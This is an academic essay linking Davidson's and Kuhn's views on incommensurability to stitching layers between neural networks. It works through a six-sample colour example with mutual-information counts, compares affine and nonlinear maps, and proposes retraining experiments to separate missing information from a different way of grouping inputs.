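The labels used in training sometimes provide further evidence. If a classifier learned from examples in which shades like sample 3 were labelled "blue", its answer "green" is a mistake by the standard it was trained on. If they were labelled "green", the answer reflects a different way of sorting colours. This seems to distinguish a difference in belief from a difference in concepts, which Davidson thought no evidence could do. But the labels express the concepts of the people who supplied them, and we would still need an argument that they determine what the network's states mean. This evidence is also unavailable for embedding models trained without category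 labels.

A network's weights don't separate concepts from beliefs. Training adjusts all of them to reduce a single loss, without reserving one part for the meaning of "green" and another for facts about green things. So full access to a network settles whether it represents anything, but not whether a difference between networks is one of concept or belief. Access also doesn't turn the network's states into a language, so in Davidson's strict sense there may be nothing to translate. Kuhn's later notion of incommensurability transfers more easily, because it concerns how people sort things into kinds, which classifiers also do.

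### Six samples and two networks

Suppose network A sorts the six paint samples as the interpreter does, into 12 | 34 | 56, and network B sorts them as Lena does, into 123 | 456. Someone who knows only which group A puts a sample in can correctly guess B's group for samples 1, 2, 5 and 6. A puts 3 and 4 together but B separates them, so any guess for that pair is right for one and wrong for the other, and she gets 5 out of 6.

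In the other direction, the best guess for B's green group is A's green, which is wrong for sample 3. The best guess for B's blue group is A's blue, which is wrong for sample 4. The score is 4 out of 6. Without any information, the best scores would be 3 and 2.

We can also count the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Naming B's group takes 1 bit. Once we know A's group, we are uncertain only for the two samples in the middle, which leaves $\tfrac{2}{6} \times 1 \approx 0.33$ bits. The two groupings therefore share

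$$I(A;B) = 1 - 0.33 \approx 0.67 \text{ bits}.$$

Naming A's group takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so going from B to A leaves about 0.92 bits missing. The amount missing differs between the two directions even though the shared information is the same. Davidson said he would neglect such asymmetries, but anyone fitting maps between networks has to consider them.

The whole loss comes from A's turquoise group. If we remove samples 3 and 4, the two groupings coincide. The failure is local, as Kuhn said such failures are. The groups also cut across each other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the cause of such failures. For example, Ptolemy and Copernicus both counted Mars as a planet, but Ptolemy included the sun and not the earth, while Copernicus included the earth and not the sun.

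Groups that differ only in fineness don't cause this trouble. If B had sorted the samples into 1234 | 56, A's groups would have determined B's, although the score from B to A would still have been 4 out of 6. So a loss in one direction may mean only that one network sorts more coarsely, whereas networks whose groups cross lose something in both directions.

### The same score from different states

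So far we have used only the networks' outputs. A stitching layer works with their states, which may contain more information. Suppose A's state is a single number, from which its late layers compute a colour. B's late layers output "green" for a negative number and "blue" for a positive one. The table gives three possible versions of A, all of which sort the samples into 12 | 34 | 56.

| A's state for samples 1 to 6 | Best affine map to B | Best map of any kind |
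|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 out of 6 | 6 out of 6 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 5 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 5 out of 6 | 6 out of 6 |

In the top row, the map $T(x) = x - 3.5$ sends the first three samples to negative numbers and the rest to positive ones. The loss has vanished because A's state is different for each of the six samples, even though its answers are not all different. In the middle row, samples 3 and 4 have the same state, so any map gives them the same output and gets one of them wrong. In the bottom row, every sample has a different state, but samples 3 and 4 are swapped. An affine map can cut the line only once, and no single cut puts states 1, 2 and 4 on one side and states 3, 5 and 6 on the other. The curved map $(x - 2.5)(x - 3.5)(x - 4.5)$ does separate them.

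A researcher who fitted only affine maps would get 5 out of 6 for both the middle and bottom rows, and could not tell from that score whether A lacked the information or the map could not extract it.

### Three diagnoses

The example separates three explanations of a loss, each of which predicts different results.

| Diagnosis | What has happened | Results that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The sender gives the same state to inputs that the receiver distinguishes | The loss stays the same on new inputs with more examples and more flexible maps |
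| Different grouping of shared information | Both networks distinguish the inputs but sort them into groups that cross | The networks' answers predict each other badly in both directions, but a simple map from the sender's states recovers the receiver's groups on new inputs |
| Map not found | The sender's states contain what the receiver needs, but the fitting missed it | Another map does better on new inputs, and a map of the same size trained from the raw inputs doesn't |

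To support a diagnosis of missing information, a researcher should also look for pairs like samples 3 and 4, which invariance-aware stitching can produce for image classifiers. Such pairs are better evidence than a low score, because a poor map could always explain a low score. The researcher should then retrain the sender from several random starts. If every copy merges the same pairs, the cause is probably the design or the training data rather than an accident of one run.

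Of the reasons a map might fail, missing information is the least like incommensurability. A colour-blind person who can't tell a red tie from a green one lacks a distinction that others can make, and he may know that they make it, but he doesn't have a rival system of colours.

The evidence for a different grouping needs a control, because a stitching layer with enough freedom can produce almost any grouping. In the top row of the table, the affine map recovers B's groups completely, but it gets at most 4 of the 6 samples right for an arbitrary grouping such as 135 | 246. This difference shows that B's grouping fits the order in which A already arranges the samples. If the map recovered the arbitrary grouping just as well, its success with B's groups would show only that A's states were easy to separate.

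The case where two networks group the same six samples differently is the closest match to Kuhn's local incommensurability, because neither network can define the other's groups in terms of its own. It is also the case in which a stitch can succeed completely. The stitching layer builds B's groups from the finer distinctions that A used to build its own, rather than translating "green" from A's vocabulary into B's. Two networks can therefore use locally incommensurable categories and still be stitched perfectly, as long as they share the underlying information.

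Chen and colleagues compared two Gemma models that each had a working direction for Greek, but the map between the models failed to connect those directions. This failure to find a map doesn't show that the models are incommensurable about Greek, just as the absence of "snow" from a phrasebook doesn't show that two people have different concepts of snow.

Real losses are probably mixtures of the three, so the researcher has to apply these tests to each group of inputs that the map handles badly.

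### Letting the receiver learn

Stitching keeps both networks frozen, so only the map can adapt to differences between them. Kuhn's historian, by contrast, learns to use the old terms herself. No stitching experiment seems to have tested for incommensurability by letting one of the networks learn in a similar way, so what follows is a proposal.

The researcher would first fit a map with both networks frozen and identify the inputs on which it fails. She would then copy the receiver, give the copy a second set of outputs for the sender's groups, and train these on the sender's classifications of some of the inputs. The copy would continue training on its original task so that it ends up able to sort inputs both ways. At first, only the new outputs would be trainable. If they couldn't learn the sender's groups, she would unfreeze the layers one at a time, from last to first.

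Suppose B is the receiver, and its state is a number from 1 to 6 that it cuts at 3.5 to separate green from blue. A copy of B can learn A's groups with new outputs that add only two cuts, at 2.5 and 4.5, and can then give either network's group for every sample. But if B's state has only two values, one for samples 1 to 3 and one for samples 4 to 6, new outputs alone can get at most 4 of the 6 samples right, and the copy has to relearn its earlier layers to do better. How much of the receiver has to change would therefore help show whether it only groups the samples differently or is missing information.

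The receiver's ability to learn the sender's groups would prove very little by itself, which is why stitching freezes both networks. The proposal therefore needs two comparisons, one with an untrained copy of the receiver and one with an arbitrary grouping of the same size, such as 14 | 25 | 36. Each test should count the examples needed before the network sorts new inputs correctly. If the trained receiver learns the sender's groups from far fewer examples than either comparison requires, it already had most of what it needed to learn them.

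Sankey would deny that retraining a copy of the receiver makes the original's categories translatable, because changing a language to translate into it is not strictly translation. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) uses the word differently, arguing that a scientist who becomes a translator has to create meaning rather than transfer it. On either view, the retrained copy is a different network from the one that failed, so its success would show that retraining can close the gap, without showing that the gap never existed.

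The best evidence for partial incommensurability would be a frozen map that fails on one cluster in both directions when limited to the networks' categories, and a receiver that learns the cluster quickly while keeping its old categories. Davidson could still say that the receiver had acquired new beliefs about colours, not a new concept, and the retrained weights would not refute him. But the researcher would know which distinctions the receiver had lacked and how much it had to change to make them.
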